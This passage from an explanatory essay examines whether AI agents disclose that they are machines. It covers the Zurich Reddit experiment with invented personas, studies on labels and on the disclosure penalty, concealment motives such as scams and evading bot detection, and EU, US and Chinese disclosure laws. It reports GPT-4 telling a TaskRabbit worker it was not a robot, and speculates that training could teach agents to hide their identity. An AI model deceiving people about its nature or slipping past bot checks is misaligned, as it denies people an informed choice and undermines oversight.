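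The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Nobody had consented, although the researchers had told one model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. The forum's rules also prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts had invented personal histories. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

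The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment before it was posted, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. They thought the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

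The need for realism may explain why the researchers hid the AI, but not why it posed as a rape survivor. Readers could not check that story and could give it weight only because they believed a person had lived through it. Labeling such a comment as AI-written would have removed their reason to give it weight, though an argument about tax policy could still have persuaded readers who knew an AI wrote it.

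The results are weaker evidence than the large gap suggests. The human comments came from whoever chose to reply, not from randomly assigned participants, and many of those who replied may not have tried very hard. No group saw the same comments with an AI label, so the experiment did not test whether disclosure would have made them less persuasive.

### What a label changes

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford tested that in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change how persuasive the messages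 were, how accurate people thought they were, or whether people would share them, even though about 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

A similar result holds for conversations, which are not much like short policy messages. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI system that argued against it with facts. Half thought they were talking to an AI and half to a human expert. Both groups' confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount.

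Labels matter more when people want something other than information. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote sympathetic replies to people's experiences. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

Disclosing the use of AI also lowers trust in whoever used it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this in all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less if the professor admitted to using AI for grading. Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI. The experiments tested trust in people and firms that used AI as a tool, so the effect on trust in an agent that speaks for itself could be different.

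The pattern broadly fits the distinction between claims a listener can check and statements whose value depends on who makes them. But the experiments used mostly harmless messages, so they do not show how people would react to a label on a message meant to cheat them.

### Choice and outcome

Whether the labels in the Stanford experiment worked depends on their purpose. They failed to make people harder to persuade, which critics of disclosure could cite as evidence that labels do not work. But if the aim is to let people decide for themselves how to treat a message, the labels largely succeeded, because almost everyone who saw one believed it. Some people may then have reasonably decided that the argument was good anyway.

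Mack's case shows why the choice can matter even when most people would ignore the label. If she had known that software was agreeing to her payment date, she could have called the office and asked a person to confirm it. She might not have called, and the eviction notice might have come anyway, but without a label she had no reason to consider calling.

To serve this aim, a label must also be noticed before people rely on the agent, they must understand it, and they must have an alternative to using the agent. A tenant who learns that Olivia is an AI is better informed, but has little more freedom to choose if no human at the leasing office answers the phone. A label that leaves people just as easy to manipulate can't replace restrictions on what the agent does.

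### Repeated reminders

Lawmakers have begun to require companion chatbots to remind users during long conversations that they are not talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, object to this in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026). They argue that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is, and that some confide in it precisely because it is not a person who might judge them. A reminder would tell these users nothing new, and it might be painful for someone isolated and in distress to hear that their only listener is not real.

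Supporters of reminders can reply that users who know at the start that they are talking to an AI may not keep it in mind after weeks of affectionate conversation. Children and people who are losing touch with reality may need to be told more than once. The possible harm also depends on a reminder's wording and timing, and a reminder could point the user towards a person who can help. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not rule out reminders, and want research on when they help or hurt.

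Their objection applies to users who have already chosen to talk to a machine. It does not weaken the case for telling someone like Mack once, at the beginning, because she did not know. Reminding those users again does little to protect their choice, so the reminder has to be justified by its effect on their wellbeing. The argument that it could hurt them is so far a prediction from related research, and no trial has tested the reminders directly.

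## Why would an agent or its operator hide that it is a machine?

An agent or its operator benefits from hiding that it is a machine when people would treat it worse if they knew. Two experiments published in 2019, one using sales calls and the other a cooperation game, found that people treated a machine substantially worse when they were told what it was.

### The price of disclosure in 2019

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia. Customers were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine before the conversation began, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

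Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller for customers who had used AI before, and when the disclosure came later in the call. This gives sellers a reason to disclose late, when the notice helps the customer least.

The other experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to exploit the other. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with either a person or a learning algorithm. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and lied to the rest. This let them separate the effect of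 how the partner behaved from the effect of what players believed the partner was.

Participants cooperated in 46% of their decisions with bots and 41% with humans, so the algorithm was a slightly better partner. But disclosing that it was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled its advantage. The prejudice lasted all 50 rounds. Telling 190 other participants that people do better when they treat the bot like a human made essentially no difference.

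### Has the penalty shrunk?

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and many people have since become used to talking to machines.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found a much smaller penalty for disclosure when a Chinese freight platform's chatbot phoned 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine. This is weak evidence that the penalty has declined over time, because responding to a call about a job is a smaller commitment than buying a financial product. The journal's manuscript number also dates from 2022, so the calls probably took place before most people had used a modern chatbot.

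Reviews that pool many studies give better evidence of a trend. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. Consumers were mildly averse to AI on average, but the aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially in judgements of competence. It was also weaker in more realistic studies. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 327 studies and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but still buy from them as they would from people.

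However, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average. An average across many years can hide a recent improvement, so this finding may not conflict with the more favourable reviews. The reviews also mostly compare AI agents with human agents, rather than AI agents that disclose what they are with AI agents that hide it.

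Two experiments from late 2026 support different conclusions. In one, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before each game raised this to 84%. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated with the AI about eight percentage points more than with a human, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance and faded in later games. Nobody played a human without chatting, so the experiment can't show whether chat removed a penalty for being a machine or whether there was no penalty to begin with.

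*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) found that players earned less when they were labelled as AI. Groups of three bargained over how to split 12 points worth real money, and any two players could make a deal without the third. All 2,234 players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human (£0.73 against £0.88). Other players left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they did join. The gap did not shrink noticeably over ten rounds.

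These players could communicate only by proposing splits on a grid, which may explain some of the difference from Anwar and Georgalos's result. They were also dividing a fixed number of points, so giving one player more left less for another.

The penalty has probably shrunk in everyday commerce, but repeating Luo's 2019 sales experiment with today's customers would give much better evidence. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of AI sales agents on commercial websites, does not provide that evidence because both of its agents identified themselves in their greeting, so there was no hidden agent to compare them with. The paper still cites Luo's result as showing that early disclosure reduces purchases. A seller who believes that figure has a strong reason to hide that its agent is a machine, even if the figure is out of date.

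### Motives for hiding

#### Sales and cooperation

A company may hide that its agent is a machine because people buy more from a human, or keep more of their promises to one. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls to borrowers who were late with their payments and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. A year later, borrowers first called by an AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. The researchers suspect that promises to an AI feel less binding. If so, a lender would gain from letting borrowers think the caller is human.

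This motive is not always selfish. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the example of someone who waits for a human at a help desk when the bot would have solved the problem sooner. They compare hidden bots to blind auditions, in which an orchestra's jury chooses better players because it cannot see them. People might likewise accept hidden bots to get better cooperation. But nobody can ask for consent at the start of a call without revealing the bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. Musicians at a blind audition know about the screen, but Laura Mack had not agreed to any such policy with her landlord.

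Hiding can also backfire. *Chatbots in Disguise* reports laboratory experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform, in which only participants who did not know whether the agent was a chatbot or a person behaved strategically and were less satisfied.

A company can recover some of the lost business while disclosing that its agent is a machine. Adding "um"s and similar sounds to the freight chatbot's speech made drivers over 5.6% more likely to respond, and Xu and colleagues found that this still helped when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from a Portuguese university, recommends disclosing before the conversation and then using emojis, humour and personalisation to keep the customer's trust. This approach would satisfy a duty to disclose, but it could also lead people to forget the notice.

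#### Access to websites

Agents that browse the web have a different reason to hide, because a site may refuse them before any person is involved. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that publishers worry about bots that read their pages without bringing human visitors, and that heavy bot traffic can slow a site for people. Some publishers block bots, and others want to charge them for each page.

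An agent that identifies itself can lose access, even if its user only wants to book a flight. The gain from passing as human is then the whole value of the task, which may be much larger than the extra sales from a human-sounding voice.

#### Fraud and political influence

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance by text before persuading the victim to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around these operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation they examined, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, mostly through scripted conversations. AI could take over these conversations, and some groups already use AI.

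The researchers then had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI. Participants thought both were human. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's, and trusted the AI more. The sample is small, and since both partners passed as human, the result measures the AI's skill rather than the value of hiding that it is an AI.

*Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine than actual human conversations* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI created more closeness than humans did in deep conversations, but only when people believed that the AI was a person. A romance scammer who disclosed the AI would lose much of the closeness that the scam depends on.

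Someone running a political chatbot may have less reason to hide that it is an AI than to hide its purpose. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a label that only identified the chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive on a policy question. Adding that it was designed to persuade, and how, reduced its effect by 6.8 points. An operator has more reason to hide that a machine is involved when a message's influence depends on who sent it. For example, a council would count a hundred letters of opposition as one opponent's view if the operator disclosed that software wrote them.

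#### Users who want the agent to pass as them

Some users want an AI to write or bargain in their name without the other side knowing. Half of Godazgar and colleagues' experiment tested whether hiding the AI would be rational, using instructions that said a player labelled as AI might be deciding for a person. The gap in earnings was £0.148 per round, compared with £0.160 when the AI supposedly acted for itself. The difference is too small to show that people treat an AI more kindly when a human stands to lose, although the experiment could not rule out a modest effect.

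*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner. When they were unsure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally, and often secretly handed their own decisions to an AI.

The most sympathetic motive is to avoid prejudice. A car buyer who has an agent write to dealers is a real customer and may intend to honour the deal, but disclosing the agent could cost him money if a dealer is prejudiced against software. The dealer may also have good reasons to care. For instance, software can open negotiations with fifty dealers at once, which a buyer typing his own emails probably won't do.

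### When does hiding pay?

A simple model covers all of these motives. An operator who cares only about money will hide an agent when

*G* > *p* × *F* + *B*

Here *G* is the gain from passing as human in one conversation, *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty, and *B* is any benefit reserved for agents that disclose. The penalty includes lost customers as well as fines.

Suppose that passing as human earns $1 per conversation, the penalty for hiding is $1,000, and disclosure brings no benefit. The expected penalty is $1,000 multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so the law deters hiding only if that chance is greater than one in a thousand. The table varies the gain from passing and the benefit of disclosure, and keeps the penalty at $1,000. All the numbers are invented.

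| Situation | Gain from passing | Benefit of disclosing | Share of cases the law must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.00 | None | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| Customers grow used to AI | $0.10 | None | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| Disclosed agents get a reward | $1.00 | $0.60 | More than 1 in 2,500 |
| Sites block disclosed agents | $1.00 | A loss of $4.00 | More than 1 in 200 |

Catching even one case in a thousand can be hard, because the person best placed to complain usually doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

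It also matters what counts as one case. If an operator holds 100,000 conversations at a gain of $1 each and then pays a single fine of $1,000, it keeps $99,000 even if it is certain to get caught. A fine for each conversation would remove the profit. (The actual fines differ from one law to another, as the next section explains.)

In the model, organised fraud is the hardest kind of concealment to deter. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than one in 2,000 of the people behind romance-baiting scams. At those odds, a scammer who expected to make $10,000, another invented figure, would be deterred only by a penalty worth more than $20 million to him. A separate fine for failing to label the AI would make almost no difference. A reward for disclosure wouldn't tempt him either, because disclosing would ruin the scam.

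Most companies are easier to influence. They have assets to lose, regulators can find them, and many obey the law without estimating their chance of getting caught. But a manager who does estimate it may guess far too high or too low.

### Rewards for disclosure

The law of war punishes perfidy, such as posing as a civilian in order to attack. It also rewards fighters who distinguish themselves from civilians, by giving them immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Corn sees the punishment and the reward as complements because neither is enough alone. Most proposals for AI agents would punish concealment but offer no reward for disclosure.

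Rewards have a practical advantage over fines, because nobody has to find the agents that hide. An operator that wants the reward must show that its agent disclosed it was a machine.

#### Access

Websites could promise to admit agents that identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, perhaps at a limited speed or for a fee. But agents would have little reason to identify themselves if unidentified agents got in just as easily. When Wang and colleagues tested seven browsing agents against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large internet security company, it detected only one. The Third Geneva Convention, read literally, has the same weakness, because soldiers would keep its protection even out of uniform, so that protection gives them no reason to wear one.

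If websites use disclosure only to block agents, disclosing harms the operator. In the table, this makes the share of cases that enforcers must catch five times as high. Honest operators then lose business to those that hide, and the sites admit mainly agents that ignored the site owners' wishes.

Sites still have good reasons to refuse some bots. A poker site owes its players a game against people, and a small publisher may not be able to afford the traffic. Requiring sites to admit every agent that discloses it is a machine would go too far. A more reasonable rule might let sites limit what agents do, but not turn one away just for being an agent when it is doing something its user could do by hand. Publishers that depend on advertising would probably object even to that, since agents don't look at ads.

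#### Clearer liability

Lawmakers could also reward disclosure by making its legal consequences more predictable. For instance, they might let an operator that disclosed its agent withdraw the agent's obvious mistakes if it acted quickly and before anyone had relied on them. An operator that hid its agent would have to keep the agent's promises. Under this rule, the Toronto dealership could have withdrawn its chatbot's offer only if the customer had known he was dealing with a chatbot.

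Companies could add a line of text to every email and then treat none of their agents' promises as binding. A tenant who had stopped looking for another home because of such a promise would be worse off than under ordinary contract law. The reliance condition is meant to protect her.

#### Reputation

Agents that behave well may gain from disclosure without any new law. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 975 people chose partners from mixed groups of humans and bots. The bots treated their partners better than the humans did. When the bots' identity was hidden, people did not favour them, because they mistook the bots' behaviour for humans' and vice versa. When it was disclosed, people chose bots less often at first but gradually came to prefer them.

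This conflicts with the 2019 cooperation game, in which 50 rounds did not overcome the prejudice, possibly because Jiang and colleagues' participants could compare the two kinds of partner and switch between them. A company whose customers come back every month might therefore do better by disclosing, but one that calls each person only once has no time to earn a reputation. An agent that treats people badly would do better by hiding that it is a machine.

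### Could an agent hide without being told to?

In most of the documented cases, people arranged the deception. University of Zurich researchers had AI write Reddit comments as invented people, and the researchers studying scams set up their AI to text like a human.

The best-known exception comes from a safety test that OpenAI described in its 2023 report on GPT-4. The model tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had asked it to write out its reasoning, and it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot. OpenAI does not mention any instruction to lie. This was one episode in a staged test, so it shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

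There is also evidence that hiding that it is a machine can help an agent achieve its goal. The algorithm in the 2019 cooperation game kept a running estimate of the payoff it could expect, and this estimate fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. The algorithm had no control over disclosure, but if it had, its payoffs would have favoured not disclosing that it was a bot.

How this applies to commercial agents is speculation. A company might train a sales agent by trial and error to close more sales. If conversations that skip the disclosure end in more purchases, training could teach the agent to skip it or to answer questions about its identity vaguely. A marketing team could produce the same result without training the agent, and without intending to deceive anyone, by testing twenty greetings and keeping the one that sells best.

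Operators can guard against this by not letting the agent choose whether to disclose. In *Selling in the Wild*, the disclosure was part of the greeting, and the researchers treated honesty as equal to revenue when judging the results. Human auditors checked thousands of conversations without knowing which agent was in each, partly to find failures to disclose when a customer asked.

A law that punished only intentional deception would not cover an agent that had learned on its own to hide that it is a machine. A duty that applies regardless of the operator's intent, like the rule on the red cross, would cover both that agent and the marketing team's greeting.

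## What do disclosure laws now require?

The European Union generally requires AI systems that deal with people to disclose that they are AI. American states have passed narrower laws, some of which cover only bots meant to deceive or chatbots that act as companions. China relies heavily on labels for AI-generated content.

### The European duty

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people must design them to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies even if nobody meant to deceive and nobody was harmed. It therefore resembles passive distinction, the fighter's duty to be recognisable, much more than the ban on perfidy.

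The provider is the person or firm that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A business that only uses the system is a "deployer", and Article 50(1) does not bind it. If a landlord in Dublin licensed a leasing agent like Olivia from a software company, the software company would have to build in the disclosure. The landlord would take on that duty only by developing its own agent, or by modifying the licensed one and putting it into service under the landlord's name. But a missing label might still count as a misleading omission by the landlord under EU consumer law, as the law firm Reed Smith points out in *Always read the label* (2026).

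The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain when the duty to disclose applies. The system must use AI, which excludes a traditional out-of-office reply. It must be capable of a two-way exchange, though one message and one answer are enough. It must also interact directly with a person. If an employee properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee and needs no notice. But the duty still applies if an employee could have stepped in and did not.

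The notice must be easy to see or hear and come no later than the first interaction. For an email, the Commission suggests an AI label at the top. It rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", and marks that only machines can read. ChatGPT Agent's cryptographic signature would therefore not be enough for a person who reads its messages. Colony Townhome's announcement to residents, months before Laura Mack's emails, would probably fail too. The line "Msgs may be AI or human generated" would probably also fail, because the notice must make clear which messages come from an AI.

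#### Agents and the people they act for

The AI Act does not mention AI agents, but paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines applies Article 50(1) to any agent that can interact with people while it makes bookings, handles correspondence, negotiates or buys things. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission reasons that people need to know who gave the agent its authority and who is accountable for what it does.

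A provider often cannot predict whether an agent will encounter a person. When an agent fills in a restaurant's booking form, for instance, the owner might read it or software might process it. Paragraph 31 requires the provider to build such an agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

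If CarEdge offered its service in Europe, its agent would have to tell each dealer that it was an AI and which customer it was acting for. This would apply even though the customer was buying a car for private use, because the Act's personal-use exemption frees private users from a deployer's duties but leaves the provider's duties in place. Google's early Duplex calls to restaurants would have met neither disclosure requirement.

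Under paragraph 40, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more vulnerable or more likely to be misled, such as when they talk to AI companions or to systems that give financial advice or handle complaints. The system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused about it. This goes further than the honest answer that Gausen and colleagues propose, because it also covers people who seem likely to be confused but do not ask.

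#### The exceptions

An interaction is obvious if an average member of the likely audience, "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", would recognise the AI. The Commission would limit the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, while a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people might take for human does not. A provider also cannot argue that everyone knows chatbots exist, because knowing this does not mean people recognise one in a conversation. The Turing tests described earlier support the Commission's reasoning, since judges who knew that one of their partners was a machine often picked the wrong one. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, considers it unclear how the exception will work beyond the Commission's examples.

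The research exception covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. One of the Commission's examples is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, which would be hard to run if the AI were labelled. An experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit might also qualify if it took place in the EU, although the commercial models behind such experiments have many uses besides research. Researchers who rely on the exception must still follow ethical standards and data protection law. A separate exclusion for testing a product before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

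The police exception applies to systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences". The guidelines mention an AI undercover agent, and other public authorities may also use the exception. The authorising law need not name a particular system, but it must specify when and for what purposes officers may use such systems and protect the rights of third parties. An agent posing as a teenager to catch predators could therefore withhold the fact that it is an AI, but an agent posing as a helpline volunteer would be harder to reconcile with the protection of third parties.

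A chatbot that lets the public report crimes must still disclose that it is an AI. This limit is sensible because a victim describing an assault is not an adversary of the police and has a reason to know whether an officer is reading the account.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has no exception for art or satire. The Act's separate rule on deepfakes allows a lighter disclosure in creative works, but a satirical bot that talks to people on social media must still disclose that it is an AI unless that is obvious.

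#### The fines

A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities may consider whether the breach was deliberate or negligent when they set the fine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement, and the EU's AI Office will supervise only some systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

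### Do the guidelines go beyond the Act?

Article 50(1) refers to systems "intended" to interact with people, while paragraph 31 covers agents "capable" of it. Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout of the law firm Stibbe conclude in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that paragraph 31 goes beyond the Article's literal text. Oliver Belitz, a partner at Bird & Bird, wrote of the May 2026 draft in Conventus Law (2026) that the Commission had considered adding provisions on agents to the AI Act through a package of amendments, but decided against it. He said the Commission was now using guidance to settle a question the legislation had left open.

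Business groups raised a broader version of this objection during the consultation. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) expected authorities to treat the guidelines as binding in practice. In its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), it asked the Commission to state that nothing in them extends the Act's scope. Its main example was about businesses that pass on AI-generated content rather than about AI agents. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, also asked that the guidelines follow the legal text more closely.

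The difference between "intended" and "capable" mainly affects agents that browse websites or talk to other agents and reach a person only occasionally. An agent built to negotiate with car dealers is clearly intended to interact with people, so it is covered under either test. A court might accept the wider "capable" test, because providers could otherwise avoid the disclosure duty by describing contact with people as incidental.

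The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, and a truthful "I am an AI agent" seems to satisfy it. The Commission has good policy reasons for wanting more, but they might not persuade the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

The Commission may also not have formally adopted the guidelines yet. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), which approved their content in July, states that they will apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions are available. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but gives no date for formal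 adoption. It offers them in every official EU language except Romanian. This makes little practical difference, because the guidelines would not be binding even after adoption, and Article 50 has applied since August regardless.

### American laws

#### Intent to deceive

California's bot law is the closest of these laws to the ban on perfidy. It passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

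The law requires proof of two deceptions, one about who is speaking and another about what the message contains. An agent that offers to buy a car without disclosing that it is an AI would probably not violate the law if the offer is genuine. In one respect, the law is broader than the prohibition on perfidy, because it does not require a harmful result such as a purchase or a changed vote.

Mack would have gained little from this law even in California. Nothing in her account suggests that the landlord meant to deceive her about the content of Olivia's emails. The law also covers only bots on public websites and apps, which may not include private email.

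#### A reasonable person would be misled

Maine's 2025 law on chatbots in consumer transactions does not require intent to mislead. It bars a business from using a chatbot or similar technology in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. Olivia's friendly, unlabelled emails would probably violate it, whatever the landlord intended.

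California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies a similar test to companion chatbots. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must state that it is not. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours during continued use, whether or not the user thinks the chatbot is human.

This approach resembles passive distinction, but it allows for context. Maine requires a label only where customers might otherwise be misled, so an obviously mechanical phone menu doesn't need one. However, the business has to judge what customers will assume, and it benefits from concluding that they aren't fooled. The EU also exempts obvious cases, but the provider must show that the exemption applies.

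In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in ordinary consumer transactions must disclose it when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI. In some sensitive interactions, professionals in licensed occupations, such as health care, must disclose it without being asked.

#### Companion chatbots

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington will take effect in 2027.

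All twelve require disclosure, but they differ on when and how often. Some require a notice only at the start, others require it to be repeated or kept on display, and several are stricter for minors. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues.

Washington will also require providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whoever the user is. Several other states apply this rule only when the user is a minor. Washington's rule applies regardless of intent, as does the ban on misusing the red cross emblem.

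These laws will not cover most of the agents people deal with in business. Most apply only to chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska define chatbots more broadly, to include any bot that simulates human conversation. But all the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes, so a dealership's buyback bot or a landlord's leasing agent would usually be exempt. California has passed a separate law on customer service, AB 1609, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

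#### Federal law

Federal law already regulates phone calls that use AI-generated voices. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers who use them generally need consent, and must identify the responsible business at the beginning of the message. This helps the person who answers trace the call, but the rules don't require the caller to disclose that the voice is an AI.

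The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. A proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing them failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered onerous, including any that might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to disclose information.

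The order could not repeal state laws by itself, and most of the twelve companion chatbot laws came after it. It called for federal legislation that would override many state laws but not child-safety laws. The parts of the companion laws that protect minors might therefore remain in force, while a general rule like Maine's would be more likely to be overridden.

### China's rules

China regulates both AI-generated content and services that imitate people. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require a conspicuous label on several kinds of AI output that might confuse or mislead the public, including text from systems that simulate a human in conversation or writing. This standard resembles the American test of whether a reasonable person would be misled, although it refers to the public rather than an individual customer.

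The labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require providers to attach labels that people can see or hear and to put hidden information in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata for this information and warn users about material that appears to be AI-generated, even if it carries no label. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own responsibility to label it and must keep a record for at least six months.

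China has separate rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI rather than a person. Pop-up reminders would appear when users first used the service, logged in again, or showed signs of depending on it too much. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to suggest a break.

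### How the laws compare

The table compares seven of these laws. It leaves out AB 1609 and the companion laws that had not taken effect by late 2026.

| Law | Who is bound? | What triggers the duty? | Does intent matter? | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers | Direct interaction between an AI system and a person | Only for the size of the fine | Obvious cases, research, authorised police work | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
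| California bot law (2018) | Users of online bots | Deception to promote a sale or influence a vote | Yes | Bots that disclose what they are | Up to $2,500 per violation through the unfair competition law |
| Maine (2025) | Businesses dealing with consumers | A reasonable consumer might be misled | No | Cases where nobody reasonable would be misled | Remedies under the unfair trade practices law |
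| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable person would be misled | No | Customer service, some game characters and voice assistants | Injured users can claim at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | The start of an interaction, then every three hours | No | Customer service and internal business use | Up to $15,000 per day |
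| Utah | Businesses dealing with consumers | A clear question from the customer | No | No duty without a question, except in sensitive cases | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| China's labelling rules | AI services and platforms | AI-generated content, especially if it could mislead the public | No | Unlabelled copies for users who accept the duty to label | Set by other Chinese laws |

Of these laws, only California's 2018 law follows the perfidy model, in which intent to mislead is part of the violation. Under the newer laws, a violation mostly depends on what the system does or what people would assume. That makes violations easier to prove, but the laws also cover many operators who never meant to mislead anyone.

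The penalties also differ in how violations are counted. Suppose a company earns €1 from each of 100,000 conversations in which its agent hides what it is. For a big company, the maximum EU fine would be far larger than that gain, but for a small one with a turnover of €2 million, it would be only €60,000, leaving the company with €40,000. Under a penalty of $2,500 per violation, the same conversations could in theory cost $250 million, if a court counted each one separately. SB 243 lets users sue, but only if the violation has injured them, which is difficult to show when the complaint is only that a label was missing.

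### The free-speech objection

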